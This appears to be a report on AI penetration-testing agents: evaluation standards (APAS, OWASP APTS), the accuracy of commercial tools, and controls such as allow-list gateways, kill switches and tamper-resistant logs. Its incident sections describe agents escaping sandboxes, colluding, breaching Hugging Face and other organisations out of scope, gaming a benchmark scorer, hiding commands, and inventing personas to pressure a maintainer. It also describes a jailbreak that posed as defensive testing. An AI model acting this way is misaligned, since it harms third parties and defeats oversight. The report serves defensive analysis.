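If the first run finds {A, B, C, D} and the second finds {B, C, E}, they share two of five different findings, so the index is 2/5, or 0.4. An index of 1 means the two runs had identical findings, and 0 means they had none in common.

A high index doesn't show that the agent is thorough. Two runs that both find only B have an index of 1, even if both miss A, C, D and E. The index also gives a trivial finding the same weight as a critical one.

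A vendor that does several runs has to decide which findings to report. If a third run finds {B, D, E}, reporting everything that any run found gives five findings, reporting what at least two runs found gives four (B, C, D and E), and reporting what all three found gives only B. A vendor could choose whichever number suits its marketing, so APAS requires vendors to fix the number of runs and the rule for combining them before the first run, and to include every run's results in the evidence. The vendor must also state whether the target was restored between runs. If the first run changed a password or locked an account, the second run tested a slightly different system, and any difference in results may not be due to the agent.

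The blog post *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026) says another standard, the OWASP project's rules for operating such systems, treats this problem as a "checkbox". APAS covers it more fully, but leaves the minimum number of runs and the acceptable variation to documents that the Alliance hasn't published.

Some vendors let customers reduce the variation. According to Help Net Security's *Picus puts AI agents on the offensive with autonomous pentesting* (2026), customers of the security company Picus can either let the AI agent decide what to do or run a library of techniques that Picus has tested in advance. The library should give more predictable results, but because it repeats the same checks, it will also keep missing the same things.

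### Why a missing finding isn't a repaired one

After a test, the client's engineers repair the flaws and someone checks their work. Rerunning the agent to see whether it still reports a flaw is an almost useless check if the agent finds that flaw in only 30% of its runs. Even if the engineers had changed nothing, the agent would miss the flaw in 70% of new runs, and would miss it three times in a row 34% of the time (0.7³).

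The Cloud Security Alliance requires whoever checks a repair to repeat the recorded steps for reproducing the flaw. If the steps worked before the repair and fail afterwards, the result depends on the target, not on what the agent happened to try. The report should then list the flaw as still present, partially resolved or no longer reproducible.

Confirming the repair of an intermittent flaw takes more attempts. Some flaws appear only when two actions happen at almost the same moment, so the attack might succeed 20% of the time. If nobody had repaired the flaw, ten attempts in a row would still fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and it takes 21 consecutive failures to bring that below 1%. The number of attempts needed depends on the original success rate, so testers must record that rate before the repair.

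A finding that is "no longer reproducible" has not necessarily been repaired. An engineer might have blocked the exact request in the recorded procedure without fixing the underlying flaw, so a slightly different request would still work. A good retest should therefore include variations, although the standard requires only the recorded procedure.

### Reading an APAS claim

APAS compresses each claim about a system into a string of eight codes. The standard's main example is "APAS BB-T2C / X2-C2-Q4 / E3 [P-021] {R2}".

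| Position | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mode | BB | Black-box: the system had no source code or inside knowledge of the design beyond what the vendor declares |
| 2. Tier | T2C | The test was meant to produce evidence for compliance |
| 3. Execution autonomy | X2 | The agent led, but people could steer it during the test |
| 4. Collaboration | C2 | People and agents could repeatedly hand work to each other |
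| 5. Assurance outcome | Q4 | An assessor can use the evidence without the vendor's interpretation or editing |
| 6. Environment | E3 | The test crossed a security boundary, such as the one between two separated parts of a network |
| 7. Affordance profile | P-021 | The identifier of a document that lists the agent's tools, credentials, network access, limits and time |
| 8. Reliance outcome | R2 | An assessor may add the evidence to other testing, but may not use it as a substitute |

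The string means that an agent led a compliance test with active human help and without seeing the source code. It crossed at least one security boundary and produced evidence that an assessor can use directly, as a supplement to other work. Few buyers could work all this out from the string, so any marketing that uses it must also explain it in one sentence, displayed just as prominently.

The standard is inconsistent about its own example. An appendix prints the same string with WB (white-box) instead of BB in the first position and explains that the agent had "rich implementation context". Both versions cite profile P-021, but a profile has to state whether the agent could read the source code, so one profile can't accurately describe both. The mistake is minor, but it suggests that vendors and buyers may struggle with the notation too.

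The third, fifth and eighth codes separate three qualities that advertising tends to merge. Autonomy (X) describes who ran the test. Assurance (Q) rates how good the evidence is, from Q1, a technical signal, to Q4. Permitted reliance (R) defines what an assessor may do with it, from R1, supplementary evidence, to R3, a replacement for some of the required testing.

A high score on one scale doesn't imply a high score on another. An agent that works alone for a week and returns 40 unconfirmed findings might be rated X3, the highest class for autonomy, but only Q1 for assurance and R1 for reliance. A human-led test with some help from an agent is X1, yet it could reach Q4. APAS does make reliance depend on assurance. R3 requires Q4, because nobody should replace a test with weaker evidence, and the rules of the compliance scheme or the assessor must also permit the substitution.

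Auditors often don't accept an autonomous penetration test on its own. Astra's *Will an Autonomous Pentest Satisfy SOC 2, PCI, & ISO Auditors?* reports that the payment-card industry's answer became an emphatic "no" in late 2025. For SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common schemes for showing that a company manages security properly, it reports that autonomous tests can count as evidence but that most auditors expect a human-led test. Astra, a security company unrelated to OpenAI's models of the same name, sells human-led testing alongside its autonomous service, so it benefits from this reading. But Cobalt, a competitor, takes a similar position in Help Net Security's *Cobalt adds Autonomous Pentest to scale application security testing* (2026), presenting its autonomous product as a complement to human-led tests for customers who need a human-led test for compliance.

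### Who wrote the standard, and what it can't do yet

APAS names four lead authors and contributors, all employees of Terra Security. The company sells continuous penetration testing by "hundreds of specialized AI agents" (Terra Security, 2026), so it is in the market that the standard would regulate. APAS forbids presenting a standard "authored or controlled by a market participant" as neutral, and by the plain meaning of "authored", that rule applies to the current version of APAS. The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes the document and isn't a vendor, may meet the separate requirement for an independent steward.

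The main concern is that one company's employees decided what the standard measures, and competitors and clients might have chosen differently. That doesn't make the content wrong. Many of the rules are inconvenient for vendors, including the ban on self-confirmation. The standard also excludes continuous operation, which is what Terra sells, so vendors can only make claims about separate tests with a defined beginning and end.

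Public review could have reduced that worry, and APAS requires it before version 1.0 or any later version is released. The Cloud Security Alliance does invite public comments on drafts, as it did for *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), but it appears to have issued no comparable invitation for APAS.

The standard is also very new. Its page lists the release date as 11/04/2026, which means 4 November, since the change log dates the original release to 23 October. At least one search index dates the same text to August, which must be an error because the text lists 23 October as the access date for its references. An earlier version, 0.9, did exist.

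Nobody could obtain a certificate when APAS came out, because certification depends on three companion documents that had not been released: a guide for evaluators, a registry of requirements for each type of test, and a technical format for the results. Any vendor that advertised an APAS certificate before their release would be making a false claim. The documents are supposed to settle many of the hardest questions, such as how much coverage is enough, how many runs a vendor needs, and how far a system's behaviour may drift before its certificate lapses. Until they appear, two honest evaluators could apply APAS to the same system and reach different conclusions.

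A certificate also wouldn't show that a system is safe to run. APAS has safety rules, including one that the client must be able to stop the agent through a channel the agent doesn't control. But the evaluation covers the evidence, and the standard forbids presenting certification as proof that a system is fit for deployment.

Cost could be a serious obstacle. The standard requires vendors to disclose who pays for independent reproduction and how long it takes, but sets no limit on either. The stronger version of ARTEMIS cost about $66 per valid finding. If a professional charging $60 an hour needs two hours to reproduce a finding, that adds $120. Certificates may also be short-lived, because a new version of the underlying model or a significant change to the prompts, tools or stored memory invalidates a claim until an evaluator attests it again. Vendors that switch models every few months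 would have to keep paying for evaluations or keep selling an older system.

There appears to be no published outside criticism of APAS so far, including of its cost. The document is long, technical and only weeks old, so this probably means that few people have studied it, and it shouldn't count as approval. The standard also reports no trial of its own methods, so it is still unknown whether its evidence packages lead assessors to better decisions.

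### How accurate commercial tests are

Vendors make strong claims about the quality of their findings. Help Net Security reports that Picus attaches evidence to every attack path. Its article *CBTS brings continuous penetration testing to enterprise security* (2026) repeats CBTS's claim that every finding comes with "100% proof of exploitability". CBTS, a technology company, uses an autonomous system called NodeZero and has its own experts review the results. Help Net Security also reports a weaker promise from Cobalt, which includes proof of an exploit "where applicable".

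All three accounts come from product announcements, and none gives a rate of false positives or missed flaws. In APAS, a finding proved only by the vendor's own system and staff would count as "validated" but not confirmed. Even if CBTS's claim is literally true, it covers only the flaws in the report, and a system that proves every finding could still miss most of the flaws present.

A buyer could write a limit on false positives into the contract, say 10% of reported findings, but used alone this limit can be a bad guide. Suppose an application has 50 flaws. System 1 reports 10 findings, all real, and System 2 reports 45, of which 40 are real. System 1 passes the 10% test and System 2 fails it, since 5 of its 45 findings (11%) are false. Yet most clients would be much better off with System 2, because it missed only 10 flaws while System 1 missed 40.

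*APEX · evidence doctrine*, from the commercial certifier Security Arsenal, notes that a system can achieve perfect precision (the share of reported findings that are real) by reporting a single real flaw. The company therefore also measures how many of the critical flaws in a controlled test the system finds, and fails any system that misses a designated one. Combining these measures is sensible, but the document describes the test without publishing results from it.

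We found no independent measurement of false positives or missed flaws in a commercial AI penetration test. The industry body CREST has begun to accredit providers that use AI, but Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* describes checks on responsible use and mentions no measure of accuracy. The closest public figures come from the university trial of ARTEMIS, where 82% of one version's submitted findings were valid and 55% of the other's. But ARTEMIS is a research system, and its developers ran the trial. They couldn't calculate what share of the network's flaws it missed, because nobody had a complete list.

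Missed flaws are easiest to measure when someone has planted them, as DARPA did in the AI Cyber Challenge. A client can do this on a small scale by hiding known flaws in a copy of its own system before a vendor tests it. The result will be rough. If the vendor finds 7 of 10 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%, and the planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The test would still exclude the worst products, and the client would learn more about the vendor's misses than it could from any of these announcements.

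## When agents acted on real systems without permission

Unlike the agents described so far, some agents in 2025 and 2026 attacked systems without the owners' permission. Spies directed one of these campaigns. In the other cases, researchers were measuring how well a model could hack, and the agent went beyond the systems they had set up for it. The researchers' cases matter more to a penetration tester's client, because the agents attacked other people's systems even though the researchers meant no harm.

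### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

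People chose the targets, built the software around Claude Code and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack. Agents did most of the work in between, and Anthropic puts the model's share of the whole operation at 80% to 90%, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. That figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't measure how much of the judgement came from the model. If a person makes 5 decisions and agents take 5,000 actions, the agents account for 99.9% of the total, but the attack still depends on the 5 decisions.

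According to Anthropic, Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results.

The operators got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm. A model can hardly verify such a claim from the conversation, because an honest tester would write much the same thing. Signed rules of engagement establish what a tester is permitted to do for a client, but a user writing a prompt can only claim that they exist.

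Outside security researchers were sceptical of the report, mainly because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other organisations could have used to check whether the same group had attacked them. Without them, outsiders can't verify the attribution to China, the successful break-ins or the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. It had to admit that its product had helped spies, but the story of a nearly autonomous attack also advertises the product's abilities.

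Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, it also added classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of abuse. The bans and classifiers protect only Anthropic's own service, so a similar group could switch to another model. Misuse of Claude has also continued. In its entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the threat catalogue Malpedia links 37 other group labels to a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, although the labels don't show how many of those groups used agents for hacking.

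### How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The instructions allowed each agent to attack one target program through one specified vulnerability. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without a direct internet connection, and could install extra software only through an internal package service. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

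The isolation depended on the package service, which the agents shared and could connect to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents exploited a flaw in this service and began to reach the internet on 8 July. They also used the service's storage to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. On the internet, they found login credentials for users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Using these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, they broke into the company between 11 and 13 July.

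The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's application at one cloud provider and a user's account at another service. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected, but agents gained administrator control over parts of its research network.

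The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

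### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had seen warning signs since May. In a training run on 8 May, an agent that couldn't reach the files it needed for its task tried to break through the package service. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet that way. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and going online without permission.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. The staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym and the agents' message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package service, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the flaw the agents had used. It resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

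Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a series of missed warnings. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the message board's significance. The repairs in early July closed one route out of the sandbox, but the agents still had a reason to look for another.

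Hugging Face detected the attack itself and cut the agents off on 13 July. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data were safe.

OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in almost by accident, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. On 19 July, investigators following up an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own network found a store of files that included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

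OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package service from its research environment and, at first, denied all outbound connections. By 25 July it had stopped training and running the internal model. In the longer term, it plans to use several independent barriers so that a single unknown flaw is no longer enough to get out of the environment. It also plans to monitor the models' reasoning and handle incidents through a central process.

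### Why hundreds of agents joined in

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The press first explained the attack the same way, but METR and Redwood reached a different conclusion about the main motive. The agents could already produce the answers. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had developed a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours.

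The agents didn't submit the flags they had obtained because they had concluded from the benchmark's published description that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

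The ranking of the agents' motives is tentative. An automated review of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classed the scorer as the primary motive for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't check these classifications in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate. The evidence that the agents wanted to pass the test is much stronger than the evidence about which part of it they thought Hugging Face would help with.

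Many of these agents had a task that nobody could solve in the permitted way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

Benchmark tasks are meant to be solvable, but in a real penetration test it is normal to find no way into a well-defended system. The tester should then report that result. An agent that keeps looking for a way to succeed is most likely to go outside its authorised scope when the client's defences are good.

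Training had encouraged this persistence. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had become more common during training runs that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through a tool provided for that purpose, and it thinks this behavior carried over to the improvised message board.

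One agent's discovery spread through the message board and led to a mass attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and over 90% of them joined the attack. They often helped when it did not benefit their own task, and some risked failing that task to run an experiment for the others.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one wrote. Another agreed but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, but such restraint was rare. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

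These transcripts undermine an early explanation in Fortune (2026), which suggested in July that the models may not have thought of the work as cheating. But the transcripts don't show that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. An agent can do considerable harm by using a company's systems to pass a test, even if it has no interest in damaging them.

### How solid the evidence is

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the incidents of that summer were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face reported an unknown attacker to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward.

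METR's investigation has more serious limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model credits. METR also admits considering how its report might affect other companies' willingness to let investigators in, although it stands by its conclusions.

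People could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. This was one of the two models under investigation, and METR says it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The counts in the report could therefore be wrong. The finding that agents knew they were out of scope is more reliable, because the investigators quote the agents' own words. But METR checked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it is less certain how many agents recognised the limit.

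The transcripts are also imperfect evidence, because agents developed a way to display one command while running another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. The cases it found were small trials meant to fool the benchmark's scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. METR, however, found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different logs. Either account is a reason to keep a penetration-testing agent's log where the agent cannot alter it.

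OpenAI also argues that its commercial products are much safer than the models in the test. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and scaffold from those products reduced the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure, in some cases more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. A penetration tester might be able to keep these protections, because they don't depend on blocking all hacking. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests on ExploitGym, and agents may face different pressures in a paid engagement.

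### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment, or while interacting with it, and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The agents had permission to solve capture-the-flag exercises with fictional targets. Anthropic had assumed that the environment was isolated, but a configuration error had left it with internet access.

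*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that the incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler puts the number of affected runs at six, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how likely an agent is to attack a real system that resembles its target, because in most runs the agent probably never encountered one.

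The earliest incident dated from April, but nobody at Anthropic noticed it until July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) adds that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed either. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by 24 July. The evidence had been in the company's records for up to three months, but it didn't help until someone reviewed them.

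Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and notified the organisations and its partner on 27 July. It later paused some training, strengthened its security and made organisational changes, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

Mexico Business News reports that all three models had wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. This is a natural mistake in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the models are told the targets are fictional and a newly discovered server looks like the next part of the puzzle. But Paganini notes that the models differed in how they behaved once evidence emerged that the targets were real. The mistaken assumption may therefore be a better explanation of how the incidents began than of everything the models did next.

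Models from Meta and Google were also involved in incidents during tests run by Irregular, the security company behind FrontierCyber. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that Irregular promised a white paper after further evaluation. When developers rely on the same outside tester, a fault in one test environment may give several companies' models access to real targets.

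### AISI's 122 runs and a later simulation

AISI, which had built the cyber ranges described earlier, also had an incident that month. It was comparing a new range with an existing one, and ran seven models a total of 122 times. The agents had permission to attack the simulated networks. AISI also gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. It didn't tell them what they were forbidden to do online, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

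AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding.

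The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer. AISI had not been monitoring the test itself for out-of-scope actions. It stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. It is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring that can block actions, and it will check that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

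Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. A single agent also took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

The tasks were hard, and errors in some of the prompts led agents to conclude that they could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But some agents also went beyond it when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so these problems don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI can't yet tell when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people. An agent that hides evidence of its actions may be trying to avoid real detection, but it might do the same if it believed the exercise was fictional.

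AISI studied this behaviour in a simulation, where no outsiders could be harmed. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again without OpenAI's filters. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have been more willing to leave its scope, but it was also a better hacker, so it may have completed attacks that the older model would have attempted and failed. The higher rate is worrying for a client in either case.

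### Which causes the evidence supports

| Case | Authorised actions | Assumption that failed | Who noticed | Known harm | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | None | The model would refuse to help real attackers | Anthropic | Break-ins at some of about 30 organisations | Account bans and new classifiers |
| Hugging Face | Attacking one test program through one flaw | The package service would keep agents offline and apart | Hugging Face, then OpenAI a week later | Theft of credentials, private data and code | Tests stopped, model withdrawn, stronger isolation |
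| Anthropic's tests | Solving exercises with fictional targets | The partner's environment was isolated | Anthropic, up to three months later | Unauthorised access to three organisations | Tests suspended, security strengthened |
| AISI's tests | Attacking simulated networks, downloading tools | Agents would use the internet only for tools | AISI, after three days | None known | Network controls and live monitoring |
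| AISI's simulation | Attacking the simulated targets in scope | None about containment | AISI, as part of the study | None, since all targets were simulated | Not applicable |

A misconfiguration explains how an agent could reach a real system, but not why the agent attacked it. In the same incident, the agent may have mistaken the system for part of a simulation, or it may have knowingly disregarded its scope, which here means that it acknowledged the limit in its reasoning before crossing it.

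The role of misconfiguration is clearest in Anthropic's incidents, where working isolation would have kept the agents away from the three organisations. The best available explanation for how those attacks began is that the agents acted on a mistaken belief, but this rests on Anthropic's own reading of its transcripts. The company also has an interest in this explanation, because it is less alarming than the possibility that the agents knowingly disobeyed.

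The evidence that agents knowingly exceeded their permission is strongest in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI made serious mistakes in its set-up, including unsolvable tasks and a service that all the agents shared, but the agents still had to break through its barriers. A mistaken belief that they had permission is a poor explanation, because agents identified Hugging Face in the transcripts as a target that the user had not authorised. The transcripts also show that instructions alone weren't enough, since the agents had been told to use only the specified vulnerability and put great effort into getting around that rule.

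AISI's agents had internet access from the start, so they didn't need to escape, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. Errors in the prompts contributed to their behavior in some runs, but AISI's evidence about what the agents took to be real is mixed, so the case remains unresolved. GTG-1002 differs from the other cases because people deceived the model about whether it had permission and directed it at real targets.

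A developer's summary won't be enough to establish the cause of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log them systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work. Investigators could rerun the same task with one condition changed, for example by telling the agent clearly that the targets are real. If the attacks stopped, the likely cause would be the agent's mistaken belief that the targets weren't real; otherwise, the client would need protection that doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

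## Rules for running these systems: scope, stopping, client consent and accreditation

Controls that restrain an agent regardless of the agent's assessment of its situation have to come from software, networks and people outside the model. Most of these controls are ordinary security engineering. Checking whether a provider has them is harder for a client, and the standards and accreditations that appeared in 2026 only partly help.

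### One proposed login

Suppose a retailer hires a company to test its network with an agent. The signed scope covers 200 addresses, excludes the payroll database and allows testing from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. At 1 a.m. the agent reads a settings file on one of the retailer's web servers and finds a username, a password and the address of a backup server. The agent proposes to log in to the backup server, whose address isn't among the 200. The server's name suggests that it belongs to the retailer, but its address belongs to a hosting company.

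The request goes to a gateway, a program between the model and its tools. The gateway checks it against an *allow-list* of the targets and actions the client has approved. It must check before every action, because the permitted hours may have ended or the client may have withdrawn a machine since the last one. The backup server isn't on the list, so the gateway refuses the request.

An allow-list is safer than a blocklist because it also stops whatever nobody thought to forbid. Guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance calls for a "non-bypassable blocklist" of destructive commands. This is worth having as a second layer, but no blocklist will contain every way to delete data.

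The gateway could still let a tool reach an out-of-scope server if it checks only the server's name. Whoever manages the name can point it at a different IP address at any time, even between the check and the connection. The gateway should therefore check the IP address and make sure the tool connects to that address.

A forgotten backup server may be the most important thing the agent finds all night, so after refusing the login, the gateway should record the server as a possible target and refer it to a person while the agent works on something else. The test manager asks the retailer, which explains that it rents the server, so the hosting company has to agree too. If nobody answers, the server stays out of scope.

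If the agent puts the connection inside a script, the gateway can't detect it, but a firewall around the agent's machine can still block it. The security vendor Aikido points out that without such a block, the agent's mistake reaches the target.

The firewall also has limits. It filters traffic by address, so it can't distinguish between the agent reading a page of the online shop and deleting an order. Two companies may share one address, as is common in web hosting, so a rule that lets the agent reach the client may let it reach the other company too. The firewall also fails if the agent can reach the internet through a service that the firewall allows, as OpenAI's agents did.

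The next day, the retailer and the hosting company both agree in writing, and a named person adds the server to a new version of the allow-list, which the agent can't edit. That night the login passes the gateway's check but stops at an *approval gate*, which holds risky actions until a person accepts them. That person needs to know whose account it is, where the password came from and how many attempts the agent is requesting. A review of 111 studies contains a similar recommendation. Someone who receives 300 requests in a night will soon approve them without reading them, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that could do damage or can't be undone.

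Once approved, the login runs in a sandbox, away from the company's own systems and other clients' data. The agent's results can still be wrong. Aikido warns that an early attempt to run a command on a target can look successful when the command ran locally. Without a check on where it ran, the agent might report that it had taken over a server when it hadn't.

### Stopping and cleaning up

Suppose the backup server slows down ten minutes after the login, and the retailer wants the test to stop. A proper stop ends the agent's processes, including every subagent, and cuts their network access. A message to the model would work only if the model read it and complied. The operator also has to deal with anything the agent started on the retailer's machines, such as a scan that keeps running after the agent has gone. This is the hardest part, because shutting down the agent may also close the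 connection needed to remove what it left behind. Operators therefore also need a way to pause the agent that keeps its connections and notes intact.

A stop button also does nothing until somebody notices a problem, which took AISI three days in July 2026.

After a test, someone has to remove the accounts, files and connections that the agent created. The list of what to remove should come from the gateway's record, because the agent can lose track of accounts it made, just as it can lose track of passwords.

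That record needs protection too. A common technique is a *hash chain*, in which each log entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. But an agent that can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all the later fingerprints, and the chain will look intact. The log, or at least its latest fingerprint, therefore has to be kept on a machine the agent can't reach.

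### OWASP's standard for autonomous platforms

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, turned controls like these into the Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS) in April 2026. APTS governs how a platform operates and leaves testing methods to other standards. It applies to platforms that vendors sell or run as a service and to those that companies build for themselves. In late November, OWASP still listed it as an "incubator" project at version 0.1.0. Its 173 requirements fall into eight domains.

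| Domain | Requirements | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Scope enforcement | 26 | Defining the limits of a test and keeping to them |
| Safety controls | 20 | Limiting harm, stopping, undoing changes |
| Human oversight | 19 | Approvals, monitoring, operators' qualifications |
| Graduated autonomy | 28 | What the platform may do at each level of autonomy |
| Auditability | 20 | Logs and the integrity of evidence |
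| Manipulation resistance | 23 | Prompt injection and other attempts to mislead the agent |
| Supply chain trust | 22 | AI providers, data handling, separation of customers |
| Reporting | 15 | Validation of findings, confidence and coverage |

A platform can claim one of three tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements. OWASP's summary says that a platform at this tier won't test outside its scope, that people can stop it immediately and that it provides an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85 requirements, for a total of 157, and is meant to let outsiders verify the findings. Tier 3 adds the last 16 and is for critical infrastructure and fully autonomous operation.

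The standard also defines four levels of autonomy, which *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* describes:

- L1: a person chooses every action, and the platform carries out one technique at a time.
- L2: the platform can run several techniques in a row but needs permission to move from reconnaissance to exploitation.
- L3: the platform completes whole attacks within limits that people approved beforehand.
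- L4: the platform runs campaigns against many targets and discovers new ones, while people review weekly summaries.

OWASP's list of requirements places APTS-SC-009, "Kill Switch", in Tier 1, along with requirements for a kill switch that saves the platform's state and a pause that preserves it. Two useful backups, a circuit breaker in the network and a watchdog outside the platform, are in Tier 2. For logs, Tier 1 requires hash chains, but only Tier 2 requires the platform to isolate the log from the agent's environment. A client should therefore find out where a Tier 1 platform keeps its log before relying on that log.

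Tier 3 is less demanding than it sounds, because at least 11 of its 16 additional requirements are marked "should", which in standards usually leaves room for exceptions. Containment verification for L3 and L4 is a "must", but only in Tier 3, so a platform could claim Tier 2 and run complete attacks on its own at L3 without meeting that requirement. Tier 2 does require a sandbox with a sound boundary, but the breaches of 2026 began with sandboxes and networks that their operators wrongly thought were sound.

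### How far to trust an APTS claim

OWASP doesn't certify platforms or require an outside audit. A vendor can assess itself, decide that it meets 157 requirements and advertise Tier 2. OWASP publishes a template for conformance claims and a guide to evaluating vendors, which make it easier for clients to ask for the evidence such a claim needs. A client could request the vendor's answer to each requirement and pay an outsider to check the important ones.

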